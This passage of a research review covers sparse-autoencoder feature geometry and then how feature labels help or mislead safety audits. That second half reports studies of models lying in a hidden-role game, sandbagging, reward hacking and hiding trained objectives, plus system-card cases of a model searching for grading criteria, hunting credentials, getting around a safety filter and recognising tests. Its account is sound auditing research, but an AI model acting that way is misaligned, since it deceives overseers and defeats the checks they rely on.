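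The 70% that Peng and colleagues found is well above Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, probably in part because small dictionaries contain mostly common concepts. Peng and colleagues also required only the decoder directions to match. The 70% is about 3,000 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a persistent feature could have almost entirely new neighbors there.

Related features can also be less similar to each other in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues compared 22 features that detect spellings beginning with "a", such as "ap" and "ad". The median cosine similarity between them was 0.144 in the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Random directions in this space typically have similarities of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the features were clearly related in the smaller dictionary but no closer than chance in the larger one. An analyst would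 probably find a group of related spellings only in the smaller dictionary.

They attribute this to small dictionaries mixing a general concept into each specific one. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the "ab" direction contained 0.36 of the general direction for "a", and the "ap" direction contained 0.34. This shared part alone contributes 0.36 × 0.34, or about 0.12, to their cosine similarity. In the largest dictionary, "a" has its own feature, so the specific directions no longer include it and the similarity disappears.

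Peng and colleagues think the same process explains why Anthropic found a feature for Alcatraz near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Both directions would contain a San Francisco component, and they should be farther apart if the dictionary represented that component separately. If they are right, the neighborhood reflects a real shared concept, but a better dictionary would show that concept as a feature rather than a group of neighbors.

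So far the evidence for this comes from one family of spelling features. The larger dictionary allowed 128 active features per text instead of 64, so its size may not be the only cause. In a related test, a general feature for "a" disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones, but it did not disappear when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Both models represent whole texts, and the features inside an ordinary language model may behave differently.

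### When close features are pieces of one concept

A shared component is at least a form of shared meaning. Features can also be close because an SAE has divided one continuous quantity into many pieces. Researchers call a curved family of such features a feature manifold. For example, a network might represent the time of day as a circle, on which late evening leads into early morning.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The larger ones covered the circle with more features, each firing on a shorter arc. If $n$ features are evenly spaced, adjacent features have a cosine similarity of $\cos(360°/n)$.

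| Features on the circle | Angle between adjacent features | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 |

With 24 features on the circle, a feature's ten nearest neighbors would normally all lie on it too, because even the tenth has a similarity of 0.26. A reader would see ten related concepts, although the network represents only one quantity. With four features on the same circle, none of the other three has a positive similarity to the chosen feature, so its neighbor list would consist of features from elsewhere in the dictionary.

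Such families also complicate comparisons between SAEs. If two SAEs placed 24 features at the same points on a circle, each feature would have a similarity of at least 0.7 with seven features in the other SAE. A match at that cutoff shows that both SAEs cover the same region, but the two matched features may fire on different inputs.

It isn't known how often this happens in practice. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single curved family took up most of a dictionary of 100 million features, which then represented only 3 million distinct concepts. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, the trained SAEs stopped dividing the family into ever smaller pieces. The researchers did not determine which case is closer to real networks.

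### Crowding in the space and in the dictionary

Unrelated features can also end up closer together because the space has too few dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the features in a larger dictionary can't all be perpendicular. This effect is small in a large space. Among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, a typical direction's nearest neighbor has a cosine similarity of about 0.08. A similarity that low is not evidence that two features are related, but a similarity of 0.5 needs another explanation.

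A shortage of features can have a larger effect. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that fired on both mathematical transforms and a question about robots from the *Transformers* franchise. The dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for these subjects. A mixed feature's direction can be close to both mathematics and films, and it would then connect them on a concept graph even if the network represents them separately.

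### Links from directions and links from text

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by linking features that fire on the same texts, whatever their directions. These links can differ from links based on direction. When features divide a circle into many small arcs, adjacent features have nearly the same direction, but they may rarely fire together because each covers a different arc. Features for "cell" and "membrane" may fire together constantly even though their directions are perpendicular.

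Features can also stay linked by their activations when their directions are no longer similar. In their largest Gemini dictionary, where the spelling features were almost perpendicular, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature was a more specific version of another. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns. They found these pairs from the features' activations. Those activations don't change if someone applies an invertible map to the network and adjusts the SAE to match.

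Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement called a concept lattice, which orders groups of features by the inputs they share. Suppose one feature fires on six texts and another fires on only three of them. An overlap score of 0.5 would not show which feature is more general, but the lattice places the second below the first. This order describes how the SAE divides the inputs, which may not match how people would organize the concepts.

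*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* compares directions with a different kind of graph. For each of 2,048 features in an SAE for GPT-2, the researchers took the 30 tokens most common near its strong activations and linked the tokens that occurred together. They then sorted the features into ten groups by the structure of these graphs, and again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.002, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

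Li and colleagues had found much better agreement between directions and co-occurrence, but they linked features that fired in the same stretch of text. The graphs here link tokens around a single feature, and the comparison depends mostly on the pattern of links, not on which tokens they connect. Features for French and for computer code could therefore be grouped together if their graphs have similar shapes.

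The choice of graph method may explain much of the disagreement, because when the researchers compared the same co-occurrence counts more directly, the resulting groups also had little in common with the original graph groups (an index of 0.030). Knowing a feature's direction-based group did not help in guessing its type, because the most common type in all ten groups was features for punctuation, digits and other symbols. Counting the tokens near each feature's activations separated the types best. These results come from one layer of one small model, run on text generated from templates.

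### What a flat map preserves

Flattening a graph onto a plane adds errors, some of them unavoidable. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for San Francisco and 20 for its landmarks. Each landmark's direction is an equal mix of the San Francisco direction and a direction unique to that landmark, and all these component directions are perpendicular. Each landmark then has a similarity of 0.71 with San Francisco and 0.5 with every other landmark, so San Francisco is the nearest neighbor of all 20.

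On a plane, no more than six points can have the same nearest neighbor, because the lines from that neighbor to any two of them must be at least 60° apart. Any flat map must therefore give at least 14 of the 20 landmarks (70%) the wrong nearest neighbor. Flat maps also distort distances. If 1,000 features are all equally far apart, a flat map must place some pair at least 30 times farther apart than another.

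Features arranged in a line would cause no such errors, so the error rate for a real dictionary depends on its structure. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using features from Gemma 2 2B but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The paper compares a UMAP map with ball mapper, which covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space. Each ball becomes a point in a graph, and two points are linked if their balls share a feature. One ball contained three features about music albums. Two of these were nearest neighbors in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness.

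An analyst could measure a map's error rate with the overlap score that Wendlandt and colleagues used for word vectors. The analyst would list each feature's ten nearest neighbors in the original space and its ten nearest on the map, then count how many appear in both lists.

Despite the distortion, large regions of these maps can be meaningful. In the early layers of Gemma, features about food were mixed with features about electronic devices. In deeper layers, the two groups formed separate regions, both on the UMAP map and in the ball mapper graph. Yan and colleagues selected the features by their labels but placed them by their directions, so the separation suggests that labels and directions agree, at least for broad categories.

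Individual neighbors were harder to interpret. A search for "fox" found features about Fox News in successive layers, and their nearest neighbor was a feature for "wolf". They may be close to "wolf" because of the word "fox", even though their label suggests television news.

### Neighbors that improve steering

If splitting spreads a concept over several nearby features, an analyst who steers with only some of them will miss part of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether a feature's neighbors can supply the missing part. Common steering methods rank features by how differently they respond to examples with and without the desired behavior, then use the highest-ranked ones. They replaced some of these with an equal number of lower-ranked features that had similar decoder directions, and gave more distant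 neighbors less weight.

They tried this with four ranking methods, two language models and three tasks, which involved conflicting knowledge, sentiment and toxic language. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points and by 1.4 on average. The gain was statistically significant in 17 of them. The largest gain was on toxic language in Llama 2 7B, where the rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

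The gains are small but consistent, which suggests that nearby directions tend to have related effects on the output. The neighbors came from a pool of features that already ranked fairly high, so the experiment doesn't show that similarity in direction is enough by itself to choose features for steering. Some random selections from a similar pool also beat the highest-ranked features, so part of the gain may come from dropping poor choices. Steering needs only the neighbors within one dictionary, so it can work even if another training run would divide the concept differently.

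## Safety audits: when these explanations mislead and when they help

Besides steering with features to reduce toxic language, as in the last of those experiments, auditors want to use features as detectors. A safety audit looks for harmful habits or goals that a model may not show in ordinary use, and a dictionary with features labelled "deception" or "secrecy" seems to offer a direct way to find them. When Templeton and colleagues published features for lying and power-seeking in 2024, they warned against reading too much into the existence of such features. They distinguished between "knowing about lies", being able to lie, and "actually lying in the real world". For example, a model has to represent lies to summarize a detective novel, but it isn't lying when it does so.

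### Three errors an auditor can make

Suppose an auditor monitors a feature labelled "deception". If the feature stays inactive while the model deceives someone, the auditor gets **false reassurance**. If it activates because the model is translating a spy story, the auditor gets a **false alarm**. If the auditor turns the feature down to make the model honest but the model keeps lying, the label has led to a **wrong intervention**.

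These errors come from low sensitivity, low specificity, and a label that doesn't match the feature's effect on the output. Checking the top-activating examples gives little protection against any of these problems. People usually write about deception with words such as "lied" and "tricked", so texts about deception may well fill the list of top examples, but a good lie contains no such words. The sentence "I am a Liberal" looks the same whether it is true or false, so a feature that detects the lie has to respond to a mismatch between the sentence and other information the model has.

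An auditor also can't count on finding the same feature in another dictionary, because only 7 of 22 safety-relevant features had a related feature on the list published for a larger dictionary.

### What silence and firing are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how differently an auditor should treat the two outcomes. Suppose 10% of a model's transcripts are deceptive, and the feature fires on 20% of those and on 1% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 transcripts, the counts are:

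| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Honest | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Share that is deceptive | 69% | 8.2% | 10% |

The figure for silence comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.99} = 0.082$$

If the feature fires, the probability of deception rises from 10% to 69%, but if it doesn't fire, the probability falls only to 8.2%. For that probability to fall to 1% when the feature doesn't fire, the feature would have to fire on about 91% of deceptive transcripts. An auditor would need to measure that rate, because some features with high label scores fail to fire on most of the new texts that should activate them.

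Firing is also less conclusive when deception is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 2% of the transcripts on which the feature fires will be deceptive. The feature would still help a reviewer choose which transcripts to read, because that is about 20 times the rate among all transcripts, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model honest.

### Lies in a role-playing game

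In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for false reassurance using a game that makes lies easy to identify. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. Each model received a prewritten transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. The model played the Fascist Leader and was a candidate for president, and two players had just asked it directly which side it was on. The rules prohibited lying in speeches but said that no one enforced this.

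DeLeeuw and colleagues tested 38 models, and all of them lied at least once. This doesn't show that every model lies often, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so, as the researchers acknowledge, the game can't show that models lie spontaneously. It does provide clear examples of lies on which to test features.

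The researchers searched the Gemma Scope dictionary for features whose labels contained words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then checked which ones fired. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. An auditor who watched the four deception features would have seen little sign of the lies.

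The paper doesn't give firing rates or compare the lies with honest answers in the same game. The game is about hidden roles, so the secrecy feature may have responded to the setting and might have fired for an honest player too. An appendix also describes two of the supposedly dormant features as "consistently flagged", but doesn't make clear whether they fired or only turned up in the keyword search.

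Some of the examples came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. The features didn't activate when Gemma read these lies, but that doesn't show whether they would activate when Gemma itself deceives.

### Steering a labelled feature

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested interventions on Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid political terms. They used a dashboard to set each feature anywhere from −1 (completely suppressed) to +1 (maximized). They tried more than 100 features, including ones for deception, dishonesty, identity and concealment. The model, playing the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. It lied whether a feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

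The banana result shows that the dashboard could control a topic, but the comparison with lying is imperfect because keeping a model off a topic means preventing certain words. The lie "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception. A feature could therefore represent deception as a topic and have an accurate label, but still have no influence on whether the model lies.

The appendix describes some exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Maximizing a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, which no one would have predicted from the label. Maximizing "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise had not, so at least one deception label corresponded to some effect. The researchers also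 consider that lying may be closely tied to the ability to play the game. If so, steering could have suppressed the lie in some of the cases where the answer was broken. They call all these findings preliminary.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, put numbers on a similar intervention. They instructed the same Llama model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered 15 features one at a time and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

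$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered about 22%. The questions have four choices, so guessing would give 25% accuracy, which is equivalent to recovering 22% of the loss. The emoticon feature therefore raised the model's accuracy to the level of guessing, and the best feature raised it to about 26%, which is within sampling error of guessing. Steering may have disrupted the model's ability to pick wrong answers deliberately without restoring its knowledge. Adding text to the prompt to suggest that the model was in real use recovered 83% of the lost accuracy.

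Without the unrelated features for comparison, a recovery of 25% might have looked like partial success for the deception labels. An audit needs both a control like DeLeeuw and colleagues' banana test, which checks whether steering works at all, and one like the emoticon test, which checks whether an apparent success depends on the label.

### Activations without labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts in which a simulated trader could act on inside information, and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into those that made the trade, those that identified the trade but didn't make it, and refusals. They then used t-SNE to plot the responses by their SAE activations. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that activations taken together can carry information that individual labels miss.

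The plots separate responses that made the trade from responses that refused, though, so a model that traded and reported it openly would count the same as one that hid it. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels about securities regulation, financial transactions, trade-execution code and quantity fields in structured data, as one would expect if only one group contained trades. Reading the responses would have revealed the same difference. The researchers also judged the separation from plots and didn't test it on new responses, which matters with about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts.

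### Finding a hidden objective

In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model, so hindsight is less likely to explain their success. Anthropic organized one in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

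Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a rerun with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were both key to finding the objective.

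In one published example, an agent used an interpretability tool to narrow its search and form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then confirmed this by questioning the model. A wrong hypothesis could still set an agent back, because agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the 42% result may overstate how well they would do elsewhere.

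In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if at least one was correct.

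The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the audited model and showed the agent the 50 most active features at each token where the feature labels shared a theme. It helped little overall. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

Labels did help in one case, where a model had learned to be skeptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Three other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often labels help.

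In another case the labels were relevant but didn't help. A model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers, and the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. Even when a label is accurate, the auditor may still have to do most of the work of forming a hypothesis.

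Success also depended on how a model had learned its hidden behavior. Across all tools, it averaged 51% on the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it, and 22% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues adopted the document training method from the 2025 audit, so that audit may have succeeded partly because its model was an easier kind.

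### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) starts from the known problem that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

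The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features and asked the model 44 questions before and after the harmful training. They kept 1,000 features whose average activation had risen, then steered the original model with each of them. They selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They interpreted the features from their top-activating examples only after selecting them, so the evidence that these features influence behavior doesn't depend on the labels.

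For the feature with the strongest effect, the top examples from web documents were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat conversations, the feature fired strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that told the model to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its nearest tokens, such as "killing", "attackers" and "assault", would have suggested a feature for violence, but the examples also pointed to a kind of speaker.

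This idea led to an explanation of the original puzzle. A model learns to imitate many characters, including unpleasant ones, from the texts it is first trained on. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate an unpleasant character, along with that character's other habits. A label about violence would not have explained why training on bad car advice had such broad effects.

Several other findings support this account:

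- Steering toward the feature made the original model misaligned, often in the style of a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the harmed models.
- The change in the feature's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.
- Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or a similar character in their written reasoning.
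- The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad. At that point the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, and the first misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The steering results are strong evidence that the direction affects misalignment, but a feature for general hostility might pass the same test. The jailbreak examples and the written reasoning are better evidence of whether "persona" is the right description. The separation between models is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose features that had risen in misaligned models. The early rise in activation is more useful to an auditor, because it came before any visible change in the test scores.

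Other features among the ten had top examples full of sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The decoder directions of the ten features were more similar to each other than random directions are, but an analyst who treated these neighbors as interchangeable would have missed their distinct effects.

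Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the misbehavior was, could measure it automatically, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. They also ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognize them from their labels.

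A follow-up on other models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), suggests how hard that might be. Most of the features with the largest changes had labels unrelated to alignment, such as conversation structure or particular tokens. Still, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell. This recurrence is better evidence than any single label, but the researchers sorted the features by their explanations, so an error shared by many labels would affect the result.

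### Feature labels in system cards

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. In the assessment described in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic first used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking. During training, it flagged any transcript that activated one of these features more strongly than 99% of a reference set did.

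With a cutoff like this, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 30 features fired independently, together they would flag about 26%. A language model therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the audited model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. This procedure targets false alarms, and a wrong label mostly wastes reviewers' time. But reviewers never see transcripts that activate none of the features, so the procedure doesn't protect against false reassurance.

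In one flagged transcript, the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score, while a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" fired. The label helped someone find the transcript, but the file searches are the evidence of what happened. In another, the model had to delete files but lacked the tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its workaround as morally wrong. That conclusion depends much more on the label, because emptying the files could also be a reasonable way to complete the task.

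In the card, Anthropic also treats the inactivity of certain features as evidence. A model that had been told not to read certain answers wrote a search that was too broad and saw one of them. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this really was an accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared, so they could respond in this kind of transcript. That makes their earlier inactivity stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how often they are active when a model plans to cheat. Someone can also change an explanation without changing the model's behavior.

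Some steering results show that a feature's label alone could lead an auditor to the wrong intervention, because it doesn't indicate whether to amplify or suppress the feature, or by how much. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behavior, mainly because the model recognized the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, but in that case the model never considered the search and worked by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behavior and stronger amplification reduced it.

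Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an unsafe action and disapproval of it. As support, it compared the feature's direction with emotion vectors derived from stories about characters who felt those emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with cosine similarities of 0.13. This nearest-neighbor explanation is weaker evidence than the steering results. A similarity of 0.13 is small, although random directions in a large space would typically be even less similar. Vectors for similar emotions probably lie close to each other, so the ten matches are not independent pieces of evidence.

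The same card describes a possible false alarm. Features for hidden struggle and fake smiles fired when the model wrote about its own circumstances. But the text itself discussed pretending to be content, and Anthropic saw no clear sign that the features indicated anything more.

### Signs that a model recognizes a test

An audit is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness" and look for it in the model's activations because it may not appear in the model's output. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes tests in which researchers suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness and measured the effect on behavior.

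For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to turn the activations at one token into a written description. Anthropic applied it to conversations with an automated auditor, excluding those that openly mentioned a test. Claude showed some evaluation awareness in 7.6% of its turns, usually without mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. It showed evaluation awareness in 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company.

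The contrast with real work suggests that the descriptions reflect something about the test conversations. But those conversations also had higher stakes and stranger situations, and Anthropic notes that the verbalizer might raise more false alarms in real conversations of that kind. As a second method, Anthropic computed a direction from the average difference between prompts that did and did not mention a test, but the scores on it were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

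Nguyen and colleagues built a similar direction for Llama 3.3 70B. It distinguished tests from real use much better than random directions did, and better than prompt length did. It classified all the prompts in one insider-trading test as test-like, and 94% of those in a sandbagging test. But it also tended to classify real users' math questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. The label "evaluation awareness" may therefore be too strong for a direction that partly tracks a question's format.

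### Descriptions in place of labels

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". The activation verbalizer belongs to a newer group of methods that generate a description of particular activations rather than relying on a label written from top-activating examples. But these methods can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept when it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens.

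These methods have not replaced feature labels. The Mythos Preview card often shows both, with each feature's top-activating examples beside the transcript. The two can provide different information. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for policy violations and secrecy fired, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, without showing that the model thought the act was wrong.

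Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help to explain behavior. They collected unexpected behaviors of language models, changed the prompts, and measured whether each behavior became more or less common. AI agents then predicted whether a given change would affect a given behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an SAE, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder.

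None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models under study or any of the three families of predicting agents. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, which an agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other. They helped in some cases, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names, and misled the agent in others.

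Most of these behaviors were simpler than the ones in system cards, and anyone who could run the model could have found the answers by changing the prompt. A concept such as concealment might have a clearer internal representation than a coding mistake. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable for detecting such concepts, but they consider causal claims based on the tools only suggestive.

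The claim that a model considered its workaround legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the workaround wrong. Neither a feature label nor a generated description tests that. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing it where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that system cards separate findings that only the internal tools revealed from those a reader could get from the transcript alone.
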